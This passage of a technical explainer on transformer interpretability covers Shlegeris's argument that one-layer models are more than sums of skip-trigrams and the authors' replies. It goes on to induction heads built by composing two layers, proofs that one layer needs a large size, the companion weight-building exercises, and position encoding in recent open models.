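Adding the two conditions on the left gives 2q + a + b + c + d > 0, and adding the two on the right gives 2q + a + b + c + d < 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. Shlegeris let his skip-trigrams depend on the position of the earlier letter, but that makes no difference here because each letter has only one possible position.

A one-layer model with two heads can do the task. Shlegeris gave his heads attention scores of plus or minus 100,000, but 10 is enough, because e^10 is about 22,000:

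| Earlier token | Score, head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score, head 2 | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

In the string ACQ, head 1 puts nearly all of its attention on C and raises T, while head 2 attends to A and writes nothing. In BCQ, head 1 attends to B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C and raises F. The same pair of tokens, C and Q, therefore raises T or F depending on whether the first token is A or B, even though neither head copies anything from that token.

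A pattern covering one more earlier token would be enough for these four strings. But softmax makes every attention weight depend on every score, and Shlegeris argued that for patterns of any fixed length, some one-layer model can compute a function that no sum of such patterns can. Even a single head can do this, and he used two only because "exclusive or" makes a clean example. He also expected ordinary training to find his solution fairly easily.

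He also concluded that one can't understand a one-layer model from its weights alone. He imagined a head that links related nouns in news articles but would be useless in Python code. The model could switch the head off in code by having it attend strongly to Python keywords and write nothing when it does. Someone reading the largest skip-trigrams would see the links between nouns but miss how the model turns the head off, because the entries for Python keywords look pointless unless one knows which other tokens they compete with and what text the model reads. He didn't claim that language models contain such a head, only that nobody should rule it out without evidence.

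Shlegeris reported, without giving figures, that some participants in a research programme had tested how well the skip-trigram description fits real language models and found it a fair but not excellent approximation.

### The replies from two of the paper's authors

Chris Olah welcomed the example, writing that he had known skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realised the competition could produce this behaviour. He still preferred to describe it in terms of skip-trigrams, and compared it to protein binding. A protein with a high binding affinity can block one with a lower affinity, and biologists have to allow for this, but the table of affinities is still correct. Similarly, a QK entry records how strongly a head is disposed to attend from one token to another, but how much it attends also depends on the other tokens present.

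Olah also thought that Shlegeris had taken the paper to claim more than its authors meant. He said that "independent" in the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" describes the models, one for each head, and not the skip-trigrams inside a head. He apologised for the confusion and said he planned to add a clarification with a link to the example. The later notes attached to the paper don't mention skip-trigrams.

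They disagreed more deeply about whether to study weights or behaviour on typical text. Shlegeris doubted that anyone could understand a model without reference to the text it was trained on. Olah agreed that such text is useful, and pointed out that even the word "bug" depends on it, since "keep … in bay" is as valid an entry in the tables as "keep … in mind". But he worried more about explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs. He had once studied how a language model does arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found a partial explanation, but it failed on ordinary text, where the same components were mostly doing other things. Weights can at least help predict what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, much as a table of affinities can predict how unfamiliar proteins will interact.

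Neel Nanda, another co-author, was unsure how much the objection would matter in practice, but he thought one-layer models were clearly not literally just sets of skip-trigrams. He suggested other things they probably do. A skip-trigram might weaken with distance, which would suit "keep … in mind", or one skip-trigram might suppress another. A head might also detect that a text is code and make all the tokens common in code more likely.

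Another of his suggestions concerns repeated tokens. Two heads with the same skip-trigram can respond to them differently, with one detecting whether a source token A is present and the other roughly counting how often it occurs. Suppose each head can attend only to A and a start token. If A scores 10 and the start token 0, one copy of A already gets more than 99.99% of the attention, so further copies change almost nothing. If A scores 0 and the start token 5, one copy gets 0.67% and two get 1.33%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the count.

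### Competition for attention in trained models

Shlegeris built his heads by hand, but *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a trained one-layer model whose two heads use the same kind of competition. Each input contains two "signal" tokens, numbers from 1 to 4, among irrelevant tokens. The model had to name the pair, and it did so with perfect accuracy.

Each head learned a strict order of preference. The first attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second had the order 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the input contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it does only when 2 is absent, so it raises every pair that includes 3 except (2, 3). Similarly, the second head attends to 4 and raises every pair that includes 4 except (1, 4). The only pair that both heads raise is (3, 4). The first head's output when it attends to 3 therefore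 reflects the absence of 2, although the head copies nothing from any other position.

A single head with at least four dimensions could solve this task without competition. It could attend equally to both signal tokens and let each one raise the logits of the pairs that contain it, which is a sum of skip-trigrams. The model learned ordered preferences anyway, which supports Shlegeris's guess that training finds such solutions easily, at least in very small models.

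*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* adds a task closer to language. The task is a simplified form of sentences such as "When John and Mary … John gave … to", where the answer is "Mary". Each sequence has a start token, two different names, one of those names again, and a marker. The model must then produce the name that appeared only once. With six names there are 60 possible sequences. The models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and their residual stream had only eight dimensions.

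A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, the model was always right. One head attended about equally to the first two names and raised the scores of both. The other attended to the repeated name and to whichever of the first two names was different, and its output mostly raised the score of the right name and lowered that of the wrong one. Its attention therefore depended on the names as well as their positions.

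The paper presents this as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, because skip-trigrams can't do the task. That is true if skip-trigrams ignore position and treat all names alike. Each appearance of a name then changes its own logit, relative to those of the other names, by the same amount, so a name that appears twice gets twice the change. If the change is positive, the repeated name has the highest logit of any name, and if it is negative, both names have lower logits than names that never appeared.

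However, Shlegeris's definition allows for position, so a simple sum is enough. Each of the first two names can raise its own logit by 2, and the third can lower its own by 1. The right name then gets 2, the repeated name gets 1 and absent names get 0. Two heads help because one head with a fixed pattern and a single OV table cannot raise names at two positions and lower them at another. The result is good evidence of how much a single layer can do, but the four-string task is clearer proof that one layer can do more than add up skip-trigrams.

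### Whether anyone "fully understands" a one-layer model

Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model the way one can understand a giant linear regression from its weights, or a large database from knowing what it means to query it. They see no remaining mystery about the algorithm, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in mind.

The comparison with a linear regression only partly holds. In a regression, a weight has the same effect whatever the other inputs are. This is also true of an entry in the direct path, which adds a fixed amount to a logit, and of an entry in an OV table, which adds a fixed amount per unit of attention. A QK entry gives an exact score, ignoring position, but how much attention results from that score depends on every other token in the text. Path expansion and the frozen-pattern account are therefore exact for any given run, but the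 statement that "A … B" raises C by a certain amount is a simplification that is reliable only where competing tokens are absent or weak.

More broadly, Shlegeris found it dubious to interpret models as sums of paths at all, because a softmax comes after them, though he never set out the argument in detail. Nanda accepted the caveat but replied that the paper's general picture of a transformer's parts still holds. The paths' contributions to the logits do add, but it is hard to say what one path does for the prediction because the final softmax compares total logits across tokens.

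Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give an example from a one-layer model that also has an MLP layer. The model correctly predicts "E" as the last token of "ACETYLCHOLINE", although its three main routes each rank another token first: "Mrs" for the direct path, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

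They also tested reading off the largest entries. Their model has 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and they expanded it into about 331 million entries. The largest direct-path entry for "IN", the token just before the final "E", raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the entry only makes predictions worse. The researchers attribute such entries to compression, since the whole table has to pass through a stream of 256 dimensions and training cannot set each entry separately. The entry does little harm because other routes usually outweigh the direct path. Large entries are sometimes informative, as with one component that responds to Chinese text and raises the scores of pieces of Chinese characters.

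Ranking entries by their measured effect on predictions worked much better than ranking them by size. Turner and colleagues could delete the 70% with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01, which means the model gave the correct token roughly 1% less probability. But almost half of the entries they sampled helped the model on average, and keeping even 2% of the full set would leave about twice as many numbers as the model has parameters. They suspect that tokens are the wrong units for a short description, and that groups such as languages or parts of speech might work better. They note that a description using better units would still have to account for competition inside the softmax.

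## How two layers of heads combine to make an induction head

Heads in the second attention layer read a residual stream that already includes the first layer's output, so what they do can depend on what the first-layer heads did. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it is the main difference between one-layer and two-layer attention-only models. If the second-layer heads read only token embeddings, they would just give the model more skip-trigrams.

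### Three ways for one head to use another

A head reads the residual stream through three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, so it can use an earlier head's output in three ways. In the table, superscript 1 marks a first-layer head and superscript 2 marks a second-layer head.

| Kind | What includes the first head's output | Product that measures the link |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | the query at the present position | (W_QK^2)^T W_OV^1 |
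| K-composition | the keys at the positions to choose from | W_QK^2 W_OV^1 |
| V-composition | the values that the second head moves | W_OV^2 W_OV^1 |

These products are virtual weights between two heads. If a product is zero, the heads do not compose in that way. A pair of heads can compose in more than one way at once.

With V-composition, the two heads together act like a single head. If the first head moves information from position 3 to position 7, and the second moves it from 7 to 12, the net effect is a move from 3 to 12. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern, A^2 A^1, and its own OV matrix, W_OV^2 W_OV^1.

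Q- and K-composition instead change the second head's attention scores before the softmax, and so change where that head attends. A single head still moves the information, but its attention can depend on more than the source and destination tokens.

### Counting the routes to the logits

The two-layer model is a product with one bracket for each attention layer:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ A^h2 ⊗ W_OV^h2) · (Id + Σ A^h1 ⊗ W_OV^h1) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

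Here h1 runs over the first layer's heads and h2 over the second layer's. Multiplying out gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E) + Σ (A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

The middle sum covers the heads of both layers, and the last sum covers every pair made of one head from each layer. With 12 heads per layer, each bracket holds 13 terms, so the expansion has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term is the direct path, 24 correspond to individual heads, and 144 correspond to possible virtual heads.

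A virtual head's attention weights come from multiplying the two heads' weights along each route. If the second head gives position 7 a weight of 0.8, and the first head at position 7 gives position 3 a weight of 0.5, this route contributes 0.4 to the virtual head's weight on position 3. Adding up the routes through every intermediate position gives the full weight, and each position's weights still sum to one. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already serve that purpose. They also imagine composing a head that finds the subject of a sentence with one that finds the previous clause.

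The number of virtual heads rises quickly with depth. A three-layer model of this kind has 36 real heads, 432 possible pairs and 1,728 possible triples. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads could suit small jobs, such as passing on whether a text is in the first or third person, for which a real head with 64 dimensions is larger than necessary. However, the 144 virtual heads in the two-layer model share the weights of 24 real ones, so training cannot adjust them separately. The count also includes every possible virtual head, whether or not a trained model uses it.

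Freezing the attention patterns leaves out more in a two-layer model than in a one-layer model, because the second layer's patterns may depend on the output of the first layer's heads.

### Expanding the second layer's attention scores

To bring that dependence into view, Elhage and colleagues expand the QK circuit as well. After the first layer, the stream at position i holds the token's embedding e_i plus the outputs of 12 heads. Call the sum of those outputs o_i. A second-layer head's score between the present position i and an earlier position j is then

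(e_i + o_i)^T W_QK (e_j + o_j) = e_i^T W_QK e_j + o_i^T W_QK e_j + e_i^T W_QK o_j + o_i^T W_QK o_j

The term e_i^T W_QK e_j compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The term with only o_i is Q-composition, the term with only o_j is K-composition, and the term with o_i and o_j combines both kinds of composition. Writing out the 12 first-layer heads separately gives 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms for each second-layer head.

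The paper writes each of these terms as A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W. A_q describes how information moved between positions before it reached the query, and A_k does the same for the key. W is a table, with a row and a column for every token, that gives each pair of tokens a score. When the information comes from a token's own embedding, nothing has moved, so the corresponding A_q or A_k is the identity, Id. The expansion leaves out the position vectors and the scale from layer normalisation.

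### An induction head on a short sequence

Given the text "A B C A" with a start token in front, an induction head should predict B, because B followed the earlier A. This requires a previous-token head in the first layer and the induction head in the second.

1. At every position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before and writes which token it was into a part of the stream that the embeddings leave free. At B's position, the stream now holds both "this token is B" and "the token before was A".
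2. At the final A, the induction head forms its query from the present token, A.
3. The head forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at B's position therefore stands for A, and it matches the query.
4. The head attends to B's position. Its value matrix reads the token that is actually there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of B.

To put numbers on this, let a match score 10 and everything else 0, except that the start token always scores 5:

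| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | A |
| Token before | none | start | A | B | C |
| Score at the final A | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.993 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

If the OV table's entry from each letter to itself is 4, the head adds about 3.97 to the logit of B. B becomes about 53 times as likely relative to a token whose logit does not change. At C, which has not appeared earlier, no key matches, and 98% of the attention goes to the start token. Elhage and colleagues describe their induction heads as attending to the start token and doing nothing when no key matches.

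The term of the QK expansion that does the work is Id ⊗ A ⊗ W, where A is the previous-token head's pattern. The Id means that the query comes from the present token itself, and the A means that the key comes from one position back. Written out,

W = W_E^T W_QK^2 W_OV^1 W_E

For each current token, W must give a higher score to the same token than to any other. In the example, W has 10 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A real W has about 50,000 rows but a rank of at most 64, so it cannot have that exact form. It can still give each token its highest score with itself if each token has its own direction in a 64-dimensional space and each score is the dot product of two tokens' directions.

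The composition has to be on the key side because heads cannot attend to later tokens. No head at the position of the first A can attend to B, so the model cannot store "B comes next" there and can only store "A came before" at the position of B. V-composition with the same previous-token head would not help, because the second head would then copy the token before the one it attends to.

In the expansion of the logits, the induction head is one of the 24 real heads, because the value it moves comes directly from B's embedding. The first-layer head appears only in the induction head's attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who studied only the attention patterns would correctly see that the induction head attends to B and predicts B, but would miss how it finds B.

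Trained induction heads can use more terms than this minimum. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models in which a first-layer head attends slightly further back than the previous token. An extra term can then compare the token before the current one with the token two places before the candidate, so the induction head can match a longer stretch of text. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream can also build induction heads by doing arithmetic on those vectors.

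### What copying in one layer lacks

One-layer models copy too, but more crudely. Whether a head attends from A to an earlier B depends on a score fixed during training, so if B rarely follows A in the training text, the head will probably give it little attention. An induction head attends to the token that followed A earlier in the current text, so it can work for a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training.

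An induction head predicts B after "A B C A" and C after "A C B A". Both texts contain the same tokens, so a one-layer model that ignores position gives identical predictions for them. Position vectors can distinguish the two texts, but they only let a head attend more strongly to tokens at certain distances, and in ordinary text the earlier A could be at any distance.

### A proof that one layer has to be large

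Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this contrast formally in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their task, the model reads n tokens and, at every position, must output the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. They showed that for a one-layer model with h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision to do this, h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to n, even with an alphabet of three symbols. A two-layer model can do the task with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows like the logarithm of n.

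The requirement for one layer is exponentially larger because it grows in proportion to n, the length of the text, while the requirement for two layers grows in proportion to log n. Doubling the length of the text doubles the one-layer requirement but adds only a fixed amount to the two-layer requirement.

In the proof, Alice has a string of k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which. If she can send only one message, it must be at least k bits long. If it were shorter, she would have to send the same message for two different strings, and Bob could not determine a bit where they differ.

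A one-layer model that solves the induction task would give them a way to communicate. Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third. They interleave their symbols, with Bob placing a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and they add a question mark at the end:

0 1 0 0 ? 1 ?

The correct output at the last position is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit. In one layer, the key and value for each of Alice's tokens depend only on that token and its position, so she can calculate her share of every head's weighted average without knowing Bob's symbols. She sends Bob that share in a message whose size is proportional to h × m × p. Bob adds his own share and computes the answer. Since the message must contain at least k bits, h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to k.

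The argument fails for two layers because K-composition lets the second-layer key at each of Alice's bits include the preceding symbol, which belongs to Bob. Alice can then no longer calculate her share alone.

The theorem holds for any token embedding, any encoding of position and any function after the attention layer, so adding an MLP layer there would not get around it. However, it applies only to models that give the right answer on every possible input, and it counts precision as part of a model's size. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) describes a later method that gives limits on one-layer models even with unlimited precision. It also cites a proof that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one head of any width cannot, so heads and dimensions are not interchangeable, although Sanford and colleagues multiply them.

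The theorem doesn't rule out a one-layer model that solves the task at the size of the models in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, h × m × p is about 147,000, while Alice and Bob would need to exchange only about 1,000 bits for a text of 2,048 tokens. Elhage and colleagues report that induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. Sanford and colleagues add that Bietti and colleagues had difficulty training one-layer models on such a task. The theorem explains why adding a second layer so greatly reduces the model size needed, but it doesn't show what training would do with a large enough single layer.

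### Predicting from the last k tokens

The simplest induction head matches on one token. Theorists have used Markov chains to test what a model needs in order to use the last k tokens. In a chain of order k, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the previous k tokens. Each sequence comes from a new random chain, so the model cannot memorise the probabilities in training. It has to find earlier places in the sequence where the last k tokens occurred and count what came next.

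For k = 1, an induction head does this without any change. In the sequence ACABDACDCA, an example from *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the three As before the last one are followed by C, B and C. An induction head gives the three matches equal scores and therefore equal weights, so C gets two thirds of the total weight and B gets one third. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer that computes these proportions. Sanford and colleagues set a slightly different task, in which only the most recent match counts. According to *The Transformer Cookbook*, a small bonus for later positions is enough to break the tie.

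The match has to score well above every other token in the text. In the worked example, a score of 10 put 99% of the attention on B. With the same scores and a single match in a text of 2,048 tokens, B gets about 91%, and the score has to rise to about 15 to bring that above 99.9%. The score needed grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

For larger k, the answer depends on which parts the model has. The first three designs in this table come from *Transformers on Markov data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024), and the last comes from *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025).

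| Layers | Heads in the first layer | Parts besides attention | What grows with k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k | none | heads and stream dimensions |
| about log k | 1 | none | layers and stream dimensions |
| 3 | 1 | MLP layers and layer normalisation | precision |
| 2 | 1 | MLP layers and layer normalisation | precision |

With k heads in the first layer, each head attends a different number of places back, and the second layer attends to positions where all k tokens match. With more layers, each layer combines a position's information with that of a position further back. The window doubles with each layer, from two tokens to four to eight.

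The other two designs pack the last k tokens into one vector by giving them attention in proportion to 1, 3, 9 and so on, like the place values in a number. Both designs need layer normalisation. Suppose the text ends in "A B", with a weight of 3 on the older token and 1 on the newer one. If the first entry of the vector is the total weight on A and the second is the total weight on B, "A B" becomes (3, 1) and "A A" becomes (4, 0). The dot product of (3, 1) with itself is 10, but with (4, 0) it is 12, so the wrong context would get more attention. Once each vector is divided by its length, the correct match scores 1 and the wrong one about 0.95.

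At each position, this design needs one code for the k tokens ending there, used as the query, and another for the k tokens before it, used as the key. Rajaraman and colleagues used a separate layer for each. Ekbote and colleagues needed one less layer because their first head computes only the code for the preceding tokens. The MLP layer then produces the other code by removing the oldest token and adding the current one.

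Using fewer heads and layers requires more numerical precision, and the precision needed grows with both k and the logarithm of the text's length. For k = 20, the token with the least weight gets about one part in 1.7 billion of the attention, too little to affect the match score in 32-bit arithmetic. These theorems show what a transformer can represent in principle, but for large k the models they describe would be hard to run, let alone train.

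Rajaraman and colleagues also proved two limits. First, a one-layer model, even with an MLP layer and layer normalisation, can closely match the k = 3 counts on a text of T tokens only if 2pH + dp + 2 is at least T/3, where H is the number of heads, d the number of dimensions in the stream and p the bits of precision. For a model the size of the paper's, with 16-bit numbers, this rules out a close match only on texts longer than about 38,000 tokens. Second, an attention-only model with two layers of one head each cannot form an induction head that matches four or more tokens, provided that attention in the first layer depends only on position. They based this assumption on a trained model whose first layer attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text. The second limit may not apply to a model that breaks the assumption or makes its prediction some other way.

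In their experiments, standard transformers with two layers of one head each learned chains of order 4, and those with three layers learned chains of order 8, which is higher than earlier work had suggested was possible. The proofs suggest that the parts missing from attention-only models made this possible. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of the equations as a detail, which does no harm for matching a single token. But layer normalisation can be part of the mechanism for longer matches, so a student should not assume that a standard transformer matches long stretches of text in the way an attention-only model would.

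### Whether training finds these solutions

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Attention with Markov*, where they trained one-layer models on a single fixed chain with two symbols, 0 and 1. This task needs no induction, because the next symbol depends only on the present one and the probabilities never change. They proved that the right solution always exists, but that there is also a bad local minimum, a poor solution that no small change to the weights improves, when the model uses the same weights for embedding and unembedding and the chain switches symbols often.

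In one experiment, the symbol changed from 0 to 1 with probability 0.5 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.8. Makkuva and colleagues found that, after a 0, the model with shared weights gave a 1 a probability of about 0.38, the overall frequency of 1, instead of the correct 0.5. A model with separate weights learned the correct value, and so did deeper models. The proof covers a single head without layer normalisation. *Local to Global* (2024) continues this work by studying how the initial weights affect which solution training reaches.

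Ekbote and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds an induction head for order-1 chains in a much simplified two-layer model. They trained only the first layer's preferences for different distances and one number that sharpens the second layer's attention, in two stages, after setting everything else close to its best value. They did not prove this for higher orders, although the attention patterns of a model they trained on order-3 chains resembled their construction.

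Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how long an induction head takes to form, using a minimal task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the head appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

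All of these experiments use artificial sequences, most of them with new rules each time, so a model can do well only by learning from the current sequence. In ordinary text, however, many word pairs are common across documents, and a model can predict them through the direct path alone. The theorems therefore don't establish how early an induction head forms in a language model or how much of the model's prediction depends on it.

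## Building heads by hand: the exercises and the videos

A student can follow every equation for an induction head and still be unable to write down its weights. Elhage and colleagues published a companion problem set on the Transformer Circuits Thread in which the student chooses each weight of small attention heads. They had found this useful for checking that they understood the mechanism down to single parameters and were "not blurring over any confusions". The set needs only pencil and paper, and courses later added exercises in code.

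The exercises open with short questions about a single attention head. The student explains what each of the four matrices controls, rewrites the head using only W_QK and W_OV, and states their rank.

The last opening question is what the product W_V^2 W_O^1 and its singular values show about two heads in different layers. In the paper's typical model, this product is a 64-by-64 matrix that turns what head 1 has computed into what head 2 picks up. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, so the student can count the sizeable ones to see how many dimensions of information pass from one head to the other.

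### Exercise 1: two heads that look two tokens back

Exercise 1 is to build a virtual attention head from two heads, head 1 in the first layer and head 2 in the second. Both attend to the previous token. The residual stream has 16 dimensions, and each head has four. Head 1 must copy dimensions 0–3 of the previous token into dimensions 8–11. Head 2 must copy three more dimensions of the previous token, plus one dimension from two tokens back.

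Many answers are correct. In this one, head 2 reads dimensions 4, 5, 6 and 8 and writes to 12–15. Each value matrix has four rows and 16 columns, with a single 1 in every row and zeros elsewhere. Counting rows and columns from zero, the 1s are in these columns:

| Row | Column of the 1 in W_V^1 | Column of the 1 in W_V^2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 6 |
| Last | 3 | 8 |

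The output matrices have 16 rows and four columns. W_O^1 has a 4-by-4 identity matrix in rows 8–11 and W_O^2 has one in rows 12–15, with zeros elsewhere. The only link between the heads is the last row of W_V^2, which reads dimension 8, one of the dimensions head 1 writes to. W_V^2 W_O^1 is therefore a 4-by-4 matrix with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so one dimension of information passes from head 1 to head 2.

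Let A be the pattern "attend to the previous token". With both heads using it, the two layers multiply out to

Id + A ⊗ (W_OV^1 + W_OV^2) + A² ⊗ (W_OV^2 W_OV^1)

The term with A copies from one token back, and the term with A² copies from two back. Both matrices are 16 by 16, and rows 0–7 of each are zero. Each of the other rows has at most one 1, in the column that this table gives:

| Row | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
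|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_OV^1 + W_OV^2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| W_OV^2 W_OV^1 | none | none | none | none | none | none | none | 0 |

Suppose three tokens in a row have 5, 7 and 2 in dimension 0, and dimensions 8–15 start empty. Head 1 writes 5 into dimension 8 of the second token and 7 into the same dimension of the third. Head 2 then reads the 5 from dimension 8 of the second token and writes it into dimension 15 of the third. The third token's vector now holds its own 2, the 7 from one token back and the 5 from two back.

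The one-token matrix has eight 1s, but the one in row 15 copies nothing from the previous token because it reads dimension 8, which is empty in the embeddings. Of the two heads' eight dimensions, seven copy from the previous token and one copies from two tokens back, which is the 7/8 and 1/8 split the exercise is meant to show. A separate head for looking two tokens back would have used four dimensions and its own attention pattern. The split can also be adjusted to 6/8 and 2/8 by having head 2 read two of head 1's dimensions.

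The design works only if dimension 8 starts at zero. If the second token's embedding had a 1 there, head 2 would copy 6 instead of 5, mixing information from one and two tokens back. Such mixing is hard to avoid in a trained model, where many components share the residual stream.

### Exercise 2: induction by position arithmetic

Exercise 2 is to build an induction head in a model that adds position vectors to the residual stream. These vectors work like addresses, so one head can look up an address and a later head can attend to the next one. The problem set calls this "pointer arithmetic", after the programming technique of adding one to a memory address.

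The position code represents position n by pairs of numbers of the form (cos αn, sin αn), each a point on a circle that moves by the angle α with every token. The dot product of such a pair with the matching pair for position m is cos(α(n − m)), which is largest when n = m. A head that copies the same pairs into its queries and keys therefore attends from each position to itself.

To attend to the previous token instead, the student multiplies each pair in the query by a rotation matrix:

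```
 cos α   sin α
-sin α   cos α
```

This turns (cos αn, sin αn) into (cos α(n − 1), sin α(n − 1)), the code for the previous position. Reversing the signs of both sin α terms gives the code for the next position.

The student then combines two heads. Take the text "A B C A" and a single pair that moves by 30° per token.

1. The first head looks for earlier copies of the present token. Four dimensions of its queries and keys compare content, and four more compare position with a negative sign, so that the head avoids attending to itself. The student chooses the strength of this penalty, which the solution calls β.
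2. Its value matrix reads the position code at the earlier A, and its output matrix writes that code into an unused part of the stream at the final A.
3. The second head forms its query from that copied code, turned forward by one step. It forms its keys from the ordinary position codes, so it attends to the token after the earlier A.

With a content match worth 10 and β = 5, the numbers at the final A are:

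| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Position code | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.87) | (0, 1) | (−0.50, 0.87) |
| First head's score | 10 | −2.5 | −4.3 | 5 |
| Second head's score | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The first head gives 99% of its attention to position 1 and copies (0.87, 0.50). Turning that forward by 30° gives (0.50, 0.87), the code for B's position. The second head's score is highest at B, but only slightly higher than at the neighbouring positions. B gets 65% of the attention if the weights multiply these scores by 10, and more than 99% if they multiply them by 50. The code also repeats every 12 tokens, so a real head needs several pairs of dimensions that turn at different speeds. The exercise uses four pairs, or eight dimensions of the position code.

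This method uses Q-composition, because the second head's query depends on the first head's output. It handles repeated tokens less well than the method with a previous-token head. Suppose A appears at positions 1 and 5 and the first head attends equally to both. With a single pair, the average of the two position codes points to position 3, so the second head attends most to position 4, which follows neither copy. Pairs that turn faster can fix this, but each correct position then gets only about half the score of a full match.

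### Exercise 3: why rotary models need another method

In a model with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, the stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. A value matrix reads that sum, so a head can copy position as well as content. According to Raschka, the position table in the smallest GPT-2 has 1,024 vectors of 768 numbers each.

Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream and rotates only the queries and keys. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the score becomes q^T R_(n−m) k, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the tokens. The value is still W_V x_n, and in the first layer x_n is only the token's embedding. A first-layer head that finds an earlier A therefore writes the same vector whether that A was at position 1 or position 900, so a later head receives no position that it could shift forward.

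In Exercise 3, the student builds an induction head without using addresses by writing the weights for the K-composition method worked through earlier. The first head attends to the previous token, and the second head forms its keys from the result. The paper's models, which also keep position out of the stream, need this method too.

In deeper layers, position and content are less strictly separated. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the start token a weight of 1/n at position n, so its output contains some information about n. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that Haviv and colleagues trained models without any positional encoding, which is possible because a token can't attend to later tokens.

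Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for such traces in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with rotary encoding. They measured how much a token's absolute position helps to predict attention once the distance between tokens is known. The effect was largest in the first five positions, fell to about a quarter over the next seven, and was small after the first 25. We would expect this pattern from a weight like 1/n, which changes a lot between positions 2 and 3 but hardly at all between 100 and 101, and so would be little use for locating a token far into a long text.

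### Position encoding in open models of 2025 and 2026

Rotary encoding is still common, but developers disagree about how much of a model needs it. In the table, the Llama and Qwen entries come from *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (Khan, Gummadi and colleagues, 2026), and most of the others come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. A "local" layer attends only to recent tokens, and a "global" layer can attend to the whole text.

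| Model | Position encoding |
|---|---|
| Llama series, most Qwen models | rotary, on all dimensions of each head |
| Qwen3-Next | rotary, on a quarter of the dimensions |
| Meta's 816-billion-parameter model, October 2026 | rotary in 46 local layers, none in 16 global layers |
| Mistral's trillion-parameter model, October 2026 | LeRoPE in three layers out of four, none in the fourth |
| Thinking Machines Lab's 975-billion-parameter model, July 2026 | a learned adjustment to attention scores based on distance |
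| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | none |
| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | rotary, on 64 dimensions of each query and each shared key-value vector |

Khan and colleagues trained models of one and eight billion parameters and found that rotating a tenth of each head's dimensions gave about the same final loss as rotating all of them. Models with no position encoding ended with a higher loss. Raschka notes that developers who leave out position encoding usually do so only in some layers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has none in its 24 standard attention layers, but its other 69 layers process tokens in order with a running memory, so the model still has information about word order.

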